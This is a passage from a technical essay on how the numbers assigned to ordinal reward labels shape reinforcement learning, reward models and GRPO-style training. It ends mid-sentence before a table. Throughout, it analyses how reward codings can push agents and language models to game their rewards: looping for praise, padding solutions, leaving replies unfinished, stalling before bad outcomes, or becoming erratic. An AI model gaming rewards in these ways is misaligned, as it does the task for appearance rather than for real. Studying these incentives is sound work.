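With 107 new trainers, the far-sighted robots did about as well as the short-sighted ones. The group with a discount factor of 0.99 had the largest share of robots that reached the goal five times, though not significantly larger than the other groups with a factor below 1. Knox and Stone then blocked the usual route. Of the 19 successfully trained robots with a factor of 0.99, nine still reached the goal another way. One of 14 did so at 0.9, and none did at lower factors. Heavy discounting avoids the loops, but the robot misses most of what it could have learned about the purpose of the task.

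Restarting may work less well in large tasks. The algorithm in that experiment recalculated the value of every cell in the grid many times a second, which is impossible at that scale. When Knox and Stone switched to one that mostly updated cells near the robot, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that the zero point mattered again because the algorithm initially estimates every cell's value as 0. Praise then makes the places the robot has visited look better than those it hasn't, so the robot stays near where it started. A constant that doesn't change the best policy can therefore still affect whether the agent finds it.

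A cap on the number of steps cannot replace restarting because, as Ho and colleagues point out, the agent can still use up the steps before finishing. With a cap of 20 steps, the coding (2, 1, 0) and no discounting, the agent earns 5 + 2 = 7 by delivering the tray directly, but 19 + 2 = 21 by wandering first and delivering it on the twentieth step.

Knox and Stone reject another fix, making every reward negative so that a robot can't gain reward by looping, because it assumes that every ending is a success. They added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal is, and expected trainers who gave only negative reward to produce robots that head for the pit. The same problem arises with the dropped tray under (0, -1, -2).

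### Treating a rating as an advantage

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) doubt that a trainer's ratings have a fixed zero. They told participants that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at a task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On average, people rated the first step of that route positively only when it was an improvement. On a scale from -50 to 50, they gave it 9.8 if the dog had been bad, -18.3 if it had been alright and -10.8 if it had been good.

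Ratings of this kind resemble an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected return from s if the policy carries on as usual. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer's rating f directly in the place of the advantage. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the step size and π(a|s) for the probability of the action, the basic update is

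change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

In COACH, a positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero or no rating leaves the policy unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) observes that ratings of -1, 0 and 1 supply only the direction of the update. COACH does not try to maximise the sum of future ratings, so it does not favour a loop of praised steps for the total praise the loop would collect. It also copes with trainers who praise less as the agent improves, because the advantage of an action shrinks towards zero as the action becomes habitual.

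MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the trial shows only what a skilled user can do.

Advantage ratings also go out of date. The step that earned 9.8 from a trainer with a bad dog would have earned a negative rating a little later, so an engineer cannot collect ratings once and reuse them throughout training. Some raters may not give advantages at all. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy if people rate each step's immediate reward, or simply mark it correct or incorrect, because the algorithm ignores the discount factor.

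Shah and colleagues' corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, and they prove that it converges for all three kinds of rating. But it maximises the discounted sum of the ratings, so an agent can again earn more by looping than by reaching the goal. Their proof for correct-or-incorrect ratings assumes a rating at every step for ever, and a task that stops at its goal breaks that assumption. Suppose a correct step earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the goal is six correct steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight there earns 4.69, while stepping forwards and back for ever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26. Looping is not inevitable, though, since E-COACH learned well from all three kinds of rating in their own grid world.

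### Language models

A chatbot that gets one reward for each finished reply can't collect extra rewards by prolonging the reply. If the training algorithm also subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward of several replies to the same prompt, any constant added to every reward cancels out, so rewards of (2, 1, 0) train the model exactly as (1, 0, -1) do.

This holds only if every reply gets a rating. Suppose the software records a reward of 0 when a reply hits the length limit before reaching an answer. Under (0, -1, -2), a good reply also earns 0, so a model could get the highest reward by never finishing its replies.

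The zero point matters much more when a pipeline adds up rewards within an attempt. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem twice, once in five steps and once in eight, and every step is rated good and earns 1. The totals are 5 and 8. Subtracting their average, 6.5, gives -1.5 and 1.5, so training makes the longer solution more likely even though both are right. Subtracting the average doesn't remove the effect of the constant, because the constant is multiplied by the number of steps, which differs between the solutions. If a good step earned 0, the two solutions would tie, and if it earned -1, training would favour the shorter one.

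The reward for padding, meaning a step that restates something already established, matters most. Under PRM800K's instructions such a step is neutral, so it gets 0 with the coding (1, 0, -1). A rater who notices only that the step is correct may mark it positive, and then it gets 1. With the *VersaPRM* coding, (1, 1, -1), padding gets 1 either way, so summing those labels would reward length.

The zero point matters for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, just as it does for the robot with the tray. If each routine command earns a positive reward, an agent can raise its total reward by issuing more of them. When routine commands earn a negative reward, giving up early can score better than finishing a hard job. A single reward at the end avoids both problems if rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a final reward of -1 counts as -0.9 one step from now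 but only about -0.12 twenty steps from now, so an agent heading for a bad result gains by stalling.

Instead of adding step rewards, engineers can average them or take the lowest. A longer solution doesn't get a higher average just for its length, but padding it with good steps can dilute a mistake. Four good steps and one bad one average 0.6 under (1, 0, -1), and five more good steps raise that to 0.8. Scoring a solution by its worst step removes the incentive to pad, since no extra step can raise the minimum, but it also gives a solution with one mistake the same score as a solution with ten.

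## What a reward model learns from coded labels

A policy usually learns from a reward model's predictions, which can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest numbers that engineers assign to the labels. Under the coding (1, 0, -1), a reply might get 0.3, which matches no label. The meaning of such a value depends on how engineers fit the model.

### The average code

Many reward models learn by minimising squared error, the square of the gap between the prediction and the coded rating. Suppose raters would call a reply good with probability P(good), normal with probability P(normal) and bad with probability P(bad), and write g, n and b for the three numbers in the coding. If the model predicts x, its expected squared error is

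P(good) × (g - x)² + P(normal) × (n - x)² + P(bad) × (b - x)²

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the slope of this expression with respect to x is

2x - 2 × [P(good) × g + P(normal) × n + P(bad) × b]

The error is smallest where the slope is zero, at

x = P(good) × g + P(normal) × n + P(bad) × b

The best prediction is therefore the *average code*, which is the sum of each label's number multiplied by the label's probability. If 50% of raters would say good, 30% normal and 20% bad, the average code is 0.3 under (1, 0, -1) and -0.1 under (1, 0, -3).

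Most replies in a dataset have only one or a few ratings, so the network has to average over replies it can't distinguish. A prediction of 0.3 may mean that raters disagree about a reply, that some of them made mistakes, or that the network has grouped good and bad replies together. More data makes the average more precise but doesn't separate these causes.

Averages of this kind also arise without human raters. *Process reward models*, which score the individual steps of a solution, often learn from automatic labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares two ways to label a step, both based on eight attempts to finish the solution from that step. A soft label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, and the model learns to predict it by minimising squared error. A hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. If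 one attempt in eight succeeds, the step's soft label is 0.125 and its hard label is 1.

A network can instead predict the probability of each label, as in Lambert's example code for process reward models, which has three outputs per step. The engineer can then use those probabilities to calculate the average code under any coding, without retraining. A model fitted by squared error has the coding built in, and the label probabilities can't be recovered from its single output. Under the coding (1, 0, -1), a prediction of 0 could mean that all raters would say normal, or that half would say good and half bad.

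### Raters who disagree

Those two replies have the same average code under (1, 0, -1), but not under other codings.

| Reply | (1, 0, -1) | (1, 0, -3) | (3, 0, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters say normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half say good, half say bad | 0 | -1 | 1 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the gamble between a good and a bad outcome, except that the share of raters replaces the probability. A reply that some raters call good and the rest call bad scores higher than one that all raters call normal whenever the share who call it good is above m.

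The justification is different, though. A rater who answers 0.8 to the standard gamble has described how much risk they would accept for themselves. Deciding whether a chatbot should tell a joke only if it pleases at least 80% of its audience means weighing one person's enjoyment against another's offence, and we can't settle that from a single rater's attitude to risk. An engineer who codes bad as -3 to deter dangerous advice also teaches the chatbot to avoid any joke, opinion or unusual style that more than a quarter of raters call bad, even if all the others call it good. Under (3, 0, -1), the chatbot learns to favour a joke that slightly more than a quarter of raters call good, even if all the others call it bad.

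Some dataset builders settle disagreements between raters before the labels reach any model. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two experts label each step taken by AI agents that use tools such as search engines and command lines. The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. This makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether the agent misread a file, but it hides disagreement on matters of taste. A majority vote also hides it. If 60% of raters call a reply good and 40% call it bad, the reply gets a 1 by majority vote under both (1, 0, -1) and (1, 0, -3). Averaging the raters' codes instead gives 0.2 under the first coding and -0.6 under the second.

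### Differences that disappear

Two replies that every rater calls good get the same number, even if one is merely sound and the other is the best answer anyone has read. Inconsistent raters soften this a little. Suppose quality is a continuous scale, and raters say bad below -1, good above 1 and normal in between. Each rater misjudges quality by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under (1, 0, -1), the average codes near the top are:

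| Quality | Share who say good | Average code | Gain from the last 0.5 of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | |
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Beyond 2.5 there is almost nothing left to gain. Coding good as 10 instead of 1 multiplies these gains but leaves them just as uneven. The reward model's errors can easily be larger than the true differences beyond 2.5, so training may favour a reply that scores 1.03 over a better one that scores 0.99. The model could learn which reply is better only from a label above good or a comparison between the two.

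The cut points at -1 and 1 are *thresholds*, and they differ between real raters. A strict rater may call a reply normal when a lenient one calls it good, so the same reply gets 0 from one and 1 from the other. This does little harm if each reply goes to a randomly chosen rater. It can even help, because a reply that both raters call good will on average score higher than one that only the lenient rater calls good. The differences do more harm when the assignment isn't random. Suppose a company sends every reply that contains statistics to specialists, and the specialists are strict. The reward model will learn that statistics lower a reply's score, and the chatbot will learn to leave them out. Changing the coding doesn't fix this, though some methods estimate the thresholds from the data.

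Predictions for rare cases also shift towards the code of the most common label. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated replies, 900 are normal, 50 good and 50 bad, and that the network can detect bad replies only by a warning sign found in 80% of them and 10% of the others. The sign then appears in 40 bad replies, 90 normal ones and 5 good ones. If good, normal and bad are coded as 1, 0 and -1, the average code of these 135 replies is (5 - 40) / 135 = -0.26, so a bad reply with the sign receives about a quarter of the penalty the engineer intended. If the three labels were equally common, the average code of replies with the sign would be -0.7.

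The prediction of -0.26 is accurate as an average over the replies in the dataset that carry the sign, most of which are normal. But training changes which replies the chatbot writes. If it starts writing more of the bad replies that carry the sign, the reward model will keep giving them -0.26 until someone collects new ratings.

### Averages that reverse the order

Psychologists face a similar problem when they average answers to Likert items, which use a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the labels as evenly spaced numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a teaching page on the subject, puts the number of such articles at 68.

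Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can lead an analyst to find a difference between two groups where none exists, miss a real difference, or find a difference in the wrong direction. These errors occur because the average rating depends on the spread of the underlying opinions as well as their centre. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* illustrates this with pairs of groups, including one in which the group with the higher underlying mean has the lower average rating.

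The same reversal can happen with three labels. One example compares a steady chatbot with an erratic one, with the thresholds still at -1 and 1 but without the raters' errors.

| Chatbot | Mean quality | Standard deviation | Good | Normal | Bad | Average under (1, 0, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.25 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Erratic | 0.5 | 1 | 31% | 62% | 7% | 0.24 |

The steady chatbot is better on average, but the erratic one gets the higher average rating because more of its replies cross the threshold for good. A coding with m above about 0.79 would rank this pair correctly. If both chatbots were worse, with mean qualities of -0.6 for the steady one and -0.5 for the erratic one, the erratic chatbot would be better, but (1, 0, -1) would give it an average of -0.24 and the steady one -0.05. Ranking this second pair correctly requires m below about 0.21, so no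 coding ranks both pairs correctly.

Mean quality isn't always what matters. If the label is itself the outcome, such as whether a patient survives, there is no hidden quality to get wrong, and a well-chosen m is enough. The criticism applies when the label is a rough measure of something finer, as most ratings of chatbot replies are.

Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't reduce the errors caused by treating the labels as numbers. They also warn that an analyst who treats labels this way has no sure way to detect those errors. They recommend models that estimate the underlying quality and the thresholds between labels together.

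### The case for averaging

Many statisticians think such warnings are overdone. Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, uses real and simulated data to argue that the standard tests for comparing averages tend to give the right answer even when the data badly violate the tests' assumptions. A later simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, also finds these tests robust, with only a modest loss in their power to detect real differences, and suggests making up for it with samples about 25% larger.

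This is a good defence of how most researchers use the tests. They want to know whether two groups differ, they have many respondents, and the groups usually have fairly similar spreads. An engineer comparing the average ratings of two chatbot versions is in much the same position. When one version gives more good replies and fewer bad ones, every coding ranks it first.

The defence of using coded ratings in statistical tests doesn't carry over well to using them as rewards. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) distinguishes the statistical assumptions behind a test from what the numbers measure, and Norman's evidence mainly concerns the assumptions. A large sample makes the average code precise, but that average still depends on the numbers the engineer chose. Training also uses the size of a difference to trade one outcome against another, whereas a test only needs to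 detect the difference.

A policy in training changes its behaviour to raise its reward, whereas survey respondents don't change their opinions to raise the average. If a chatbot's mean quality is 0.5, increasing the standard deviation from 0.25 to 1 raises its average code from 0.02 to 0.24 under (1, 0, -1), without making the average reply any better. This effect would cause an occasional false finding in a survey, when two groups happen to differ in spread, but in training it gives the policy an incentive to become more erratic for as long as that raises its reward. A reply with a single rating also lacks a protection that defenders of averaging cite for proper Likert scales, which add up many items and so smooth out the quirks of each one.

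### Neutral steps

The PRM800K dataset of labelled mathematics steps allows a direct comparison of two codings. Lightman and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probabilities of positive, neutral and negative, then used it to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They scored each step by its probability of being positive, either adding the probability of neutral or leaving it out. For the whole solution they took either the product of the step scores or the lowest one. The chosen solution had the right final answer this often:

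| Neutral counts as | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The experiment compares the two ends of m's range, 1 when neutral counts as positive and 0 when it counts as negative. The codings differ by at most 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500. With the lowest step score, the order of the two codings reverses, with a difference of one problem. Lightman and colleagues called the differences minor and counted neutral steps as positive from then on.

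The choice of m could matter more than this result suggests, because the experiment checked only the final answer, and a step that is correct but makes no progress doesn't change the answer. The model that wrote the solutions also never trained on the scores, so it couldn't adapt to them. The scores themselves change a great deal with m. Take a step with a 30% chance of being positive, 60% of being neutral and 10% of being negative. It scores 0.9 if neutral counts as positive and 0.3 if it counts as negative, so three such steps multiply to 0.73 or 0.03. A policy would lose nearly all its reward by padding its solutions with such steps if it trained on the second score, but little if it trained on the first.

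Most later step-level models have counted the neutral label as positive or dropped it. According to *ProcessBench* (2024), the developers of the Qwen models trained a step-level model on PRM800K, counting both 1 and 0 as positive. *VersaPRM* also merges its middle label with the top one, while *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines step labels as correct or incorrect from the start. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) observes a drawback expected from the arithmetic: standard process reward models often give favourable scores to steps that are valid but unnecessary.

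*PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite extreme, perhaps unintentionally. Its annotators label steps 1, 0 or -1, but the reward for a step is only the predicted probability of the positive label. A step that is certain to be neutral therefore earns 0, the same as one that is certain to be wrong. So m is 0, not the 0.5 that the numbers in the labelling instructions suggest.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, avoid the choice by keeping the three probabilities separate. Their evaluator, ReasonEval, reports a validity score, P(positive) + P(neutral), and a redundancy score, P(neutral). The validity score codes positive, neutral and negative as (1, 1, 0). The redundancy score codes them as (0, 1, 0), which doesn't follow the order of the labels, but that is fine because the score is meant to find padding rather than measure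 quality.

Keeping the labels apart seems to preserve useful information. Xia and colleagues tested how often an evaluator ranks a random redundant step as more redundant than a random useful one, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on correct and incorrect labels scored 53.0%, while ReasonEval, which uses the same base model but keeps the labels apart, scored 70.9%. Part of the gap may come from the first model's labels, which were generated automatically and were noisier, since that model was also worse at finding errors (77.2% against 85.7%). But the gap is about twice as large for redundancy, as one would expect if two labels can't express it.

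"Neutral" is difficult partly because it can mean either that a step has middling value or that the rater isn't sure. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a model around the second meaning. It has no step labels, so it marks every step as right if the final answer is right and as wrong otherwise. Many of these marks are false. The network therefore predicts three probabilities, for right, wrong and a "buffer" that absorbs doubtful cases. If a step is marked "right", training pushes the sum of right and buffer towards 1, so the network can fit the mark without giving "right" a high probability. Training also leaves the buffer out of the sum at random, to stop the network from putting all the probability there.

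On a test of finding the first wrong step, this model scored 53.0, compared with 28.9 for one trained on automatic step labels and 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The buffer probably explains only part of the improvement. In a trial with a fifth of the data, randomising the buffer raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3, and also giving extra weight to the last step raised it to 49.1.

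For agents that use tools, the neutral label has a clearer purpose. An agent that opens a valid web address and finds the page missing has done nothing wrong, but it hasn't made progress. Fan and colleagues code such steps as 0 so that agents aren't penalised for necessary exploration. Neutral steps make up only about 3% to 10% of the steps in each part of their benchmark. The language models they examined as judges were least accurate at recognising these steps and often marked them as positive.

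If a model of this kind supplies the rewards, its mistakes change the coding. Suppose a judge recognises good and bad steps perfectly but marks half of the neutral ones as positive and a tenth as negative. A neutral step then earns 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4 on average, so m is effectively 0.7 instead of the 0.5 the engineer chose. Longer lists of labels allow more such shifts. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, sorts steps into nine classes and gives each class a score that feeds into the reward.

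### A logarithmic coding

An engineer can also let a formula choose the numbers. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, train a reward model on ratings of short segments of a simulated robot's behaviour. They number the ratings from 0 upwards, add up the rating once for every step in the segment, and use

target reward = log(1 + 0.5 × summed rating)

The reward model then learns to predict this target by minimising squared error. With three labels and a segment of one step, the summed ratings are 0, 1 and 2, so the targets are log 1 = 0, log 1.5 = 0.41 and log 2 = 0.69. The middle position m is the middle target divided by the top one, 0.41 / 0.69, or about 0.59. With fifty steps, the sums are 0, 50 and 100, and the targets are 0, log 26 = 3.26 and log 51 = 3.93, so m is about 0.83.

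Segment length is a technical setting, but here it determines how cautious the robot should be. A behaviour that ends in either a good or a bad segment has to succeed 59% of the time to beat one that always ends in a normal segment at the first segment length, and 83% of the time at the second. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm because it compresses large values and keeps training stable when most early segments, produced by a random policy, have low ratings. Those are reasonable engineering concerns, but they are unrelated to how much better a good segment is than a normal one, and the formula isn't derived from anything raters said about the value of the labels.

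The full method combines this squared-error target with one from rating-based reinforcement learning, which trains the network to predict the rating class. Wu and colleagues point out that this second target penalises a wrong class regardless of how far it is from the right one. The network learns how much weight to give each target. Wu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, with two to six rating classes and ten runs per setting. The full method generally beat versions that used only one target or weighted the two equally. The exceptions were pole balancing and walking, with two and four classes, where the equal-weight version or the squared-error version did slightly better.

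These results provide little evidence about the effect of the coding, because none of the versions replaced the logarithm with evenly spaced numbers, and with two classes there is no middle label to assign a number to. Wu and colleagues also used synthetic ratings, generating 2,000 for each setting by dividing the task's true reward at boundaries they set by hand. Such ratings contain no disagreement, no mistakes and no mixture of strict and lenient raters, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes an average code hard to interpret.

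## How the training algorithm transforms the numbers

A training algorithm may use only part of the information in a coding. To see which part, suppose each reply's reward is exactly the number assigned to its label, and a chatbot's replies to one prompt are 20% good, 60% normal and 20% bad.

### Picking the best of several replies

In *best-of-n* selection, the chatbot writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the winner is good unless all four replies are worse than good, so the chance of a good winner is 1 - 0.8⁴ = 59%. The winner is bad only if all four replies are bad, which has a 0.2⁴ = 0.16% chance. These chances are the same for (1, 0, -1), (1, 0, -3) and (100, 3, 2), because only the order of the scores affects which reply is kept. The same is true of rejection sampling, which Lambert breaks down into generating replies, scoring them and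 fine-tuning the model, if engineers keep the top reply to each prompt.

The coding can still affect which reply best-of-n picks, because it affects the reward model's scores. Depending on m, a reply that divides raters can score above or below one that they all call normal.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

When engineers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores, they usually add a *KL penalty*, which charges the chatbot for moving away from a reference model, normally the version before this stage of training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that a reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. The policy then maximises

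expected reward - b × average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the policy's probability of reply y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and b is the strength of the penalty.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise this total. The gain from a little more probability on y is r(y) - b log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) - b, so this quantity must be the same for every reply. Solving for π(y) gives

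π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With b = 1 and the coding (1, 0, -1), the three labels get weights of 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.074. Dividing by their sum, 1.217, gives the second row below.

| Coding (good, normal, bad) | Good | Normal | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0, -1) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
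| (2, 1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| (2, 0, -2) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0, -3) | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Adding 1 to every code changes nothing, because the constant cancels in Z. Doubling every code has the same effect as halving b. An engineer who replaces (1, 0, -1) with (2, 0, -2) without changing b therefore weakens the penalty, perhaps unintentionally.

The difference between two codes, divided by b, determines how far training shifts the odds between their labels. Under both (1, 0, -1) and (1, 0, -3), the odds of good against normal rise from 1:3 to about 0.91:1, and the harsher penalty only makes bad replies rarer. So a large penalty for bad does not make a chatbot timid if it can distinguish its good replies from the others. If it can't, the exponent contains the reply's expected code, and the rule for gambles applies again.

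The size of the reward also matters when the objective contains other terms. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) rescales its learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, since the scale of a reward learned from comparisons is arbitrary. According to the paper, changing the learning rate and the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, would have had the same effect.

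### Zero or minus one for a wrong answer

A *policy gradient* algorithm improves the policy in small steps. It samples a reply, then makes the same kind of update as COACH, with the reward r in place of a trainer's rating:

change in θ = α × r × ∇ log π(y)

As before, α is the step size, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes reply y more likely.

For tasks with checkable answers, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that a correct answer typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0 or -1. The second scheme is the first one doubled, minus 1. Doubling acts like a larger step size. The constant adds nothing on average, because its expected contribution is

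-1 × Σ π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = -1 × Σ ∇π(y) = -1 × ∇(Σ π(y)) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The expected gradients of the two schemes therefore point in the same direction, and one is twice as long as the other.

Single updates can look very different, though. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write out the updates for groups of answers to one prompt and show that the plain algorithm with rewards of 1 and 0 learns only from correct answers. For eight answers, the possibilities are:

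| Rewards for right and wrong | All eight right | All eight wrong | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Raise all | No change | Raise the right ones |
| 1 and -1 | Raise all | Lower all | Raise the right ones, lower the wrong ones |
| Either, minus the group's mean | No change | No change | Raise the right ones, lower the wrong ones |

The two schemes also differ in how noisy their updates are. Suppose a policy has one parameter and two possible answers, and gives the right one with probability p. If we halve the updates for rewards of 1 and -1 so that the averages match, the variance of one update is p(1 - p)³ for rewards of 1 and 0, and p(1 - p)(½ - p)² for 1 and -1. At p = 0.1 these are 0.073 and 0.014. Rewards of 1 and 0 are noisier here because they change the policy only when it gives the right answer, which is rare. At p = 0.9 the variances are 0.0009 and 0.0144, so rewards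 of 1 and 0 are much less noisy. The variances are equal at p = 0.75.

Subtracting a *baseline*, usually the mean reward of a group of replies to the same prompt, turns each reward into an estimate of that reply's advantage. The leave-one-out baseline instead uses the mean reward of the other replies in the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the two baselines give the same advantages up to a constant factor. With either baseline, a constant added to every code cancels in every group, not just on average.

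With a baseline, training can also push a normal reply up or down depending on the other replies in its group. If the rewards are rescaled to 1 for good, m for normal and 0 for bad, a normal reply has a positive advantage exactly when m is greater than the share of good replies among the group's good and bad ones. In a group with three good replies, one bad and one normal, rewards of (1, 0, -1) make the normal reply less likely, (1, 0, -3) do not push it either way, and (1, 0, -4) make it more likely. The same rule applies to choosing between a certain normal reply and a gamble between good and bad, with the group's share of good replies as the chance of success.

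### Rewarding right answers or punishing wrong ones

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested what each half of the (1, -1) scheme contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, using only the right answers in one version and only the wrong ones in another. A third version used both but cut the reward for right answers to 0.1. They compared all three with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that uses both right and wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

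| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers worth 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, a model that was never rewarded for right answers did nearly as well on the first attempt as one trained with GRPO, and it kept the variety that lets repeated attempts succeed. The AIME figures are weaker evidence because that test has 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is a single problem.

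These results are surprising given the argument about baselines. Training only on right answers is equivalent to using rewards of (1, 0), and training only on wrong answers is equivalent to using (0, -1). The expected gradients for these two schemes and for (0.1, -1) all point the same way, so with unlimited samples and tiny steps all three would follow the same path. The differences must come from practical matters such as small samples, finite steps and how the software averages updates.

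Zhu and colleagues' analysis of single updates suggests how this could happen. Raising the probability of a sampled correct answer lowers the probability of every other answer, including other correct ones. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer spreads that probability over the alternatives, mostly those that were already likely. Suppose a model solves a problem by one valid method 60% of the time and by another 2% of the time. Eight samples will miss the second method 85% of the time, and when they do, an update that uses only the correct answers makes that method rarer. On average, the large boost the method gets the few times it is sampled makes up for this, but a method whose probability has drifted close to zero may never be sampled again.

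Other experiments gave mostly similar results. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, computed GRPO's advantages as usual and then discarded either the positive or the negative ones. On four tests unlike the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.8 before training, 61.3 with only positive advantages, and 64.7 with either only negative ones or both. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on right answers alone quickly makes outputs less varied and shorter, while training on wrong answers alone keeps them varied and makes them longer. It concludes that a model needs both kinds of training.

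Penalizing wrong answers works less well when the model is weak at the task. On logic problems that models struggled with, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on right answers consistently beat training on wrong ones. This is probably because making a wrong answer less likely helps only if the model's other guesses include a right one.

All these experiments used two labels. If the results carry over to three, the choice of which label gets zero matters in any algorithm without a baseline. With rewards of (2, 1, 0) for good, normal and bad replies, the algorithm makes good and normal replies more likely and ignores bad ones. With (0, -1, -2), it ignores good replies and makes the others less likely, which probably keeps the chatbot's replies more varied.

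### Failures that beat the average

When there are more than two levels of reward, a bad output can have a positive advantage if its reward is above the mean for its group. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, observed this while training a model to judge which of two answers is correct. The reward was 1 for a confident right verdict, 0.5 for a hesitant right one, -1 for a tie or a hesitant wrong verdict, and -2 for a confident wrong one. In one group the mean reward was -1.125, so a hesitant wrong verdict had an advantage of -1 + 1.125 = 0.125, and training made it more likely. In a batch from early in training, 18% of outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

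The proposed remedy is to use the group mean as the baseline when it is above zero, and zero otherwise. A model trained on code with this method gave at least one right verdict in 16 attempts on 90.1% of mathematics problems, against 88.8% for GRPO. That gain is only about two of 157 problems, so it is a weak result. On code itself, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 87.8% against 87.2%. Replacing the judge's 0-to-10 rating scale with a four-level one had a bigger effect, raising average accuracy on code from 37% to 56%.

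The original behaviour may not have been a mistake. Garg and colleagues treated a hesitant error as better than a confident one by scoring them -1 and -2 respectively, so an algorithm that maximises expected reward should prefer the hesitant error. If they had given every failure the same number, no failure could have scored above its group's mean, but the judge would have learned nothing from the difference between hesitant and confident errors. The choice of numbers therefore depends on whether that difference is worth teaching.

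### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step called *group normalisation*:

advantage = (r - mean) / standard deviation

If a group contains only two distinct rewards, their values have no effect on the advantages. Call the higher reward h and the lower one l, and let q be the share of outputs that earn h. The mean is l + q(h - l), so the outputs that earn h are (1 - q)(h - l) above it and the others are q(h - l) below it. The variance is

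q × (1 - q)²(h - l)² + (1 - q) × q²(h - l)² = q(1 - q)(h - l)²

and the standard deviation is √(q(1 - q)) × (h - l). Dividing by it cancels h - l and leaves

- √((1 - q) / q) for each output that earned h
- -√(q / (1 - q)) for each output that earned l

If two answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets -0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0, 1 or 100. Raising the penalty to discourage wrong answers therefore has no effect in such a group.

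The spacing has an effect only when all three labels appear together. For a group with one good, one normal and one bad reply, the advantages are:

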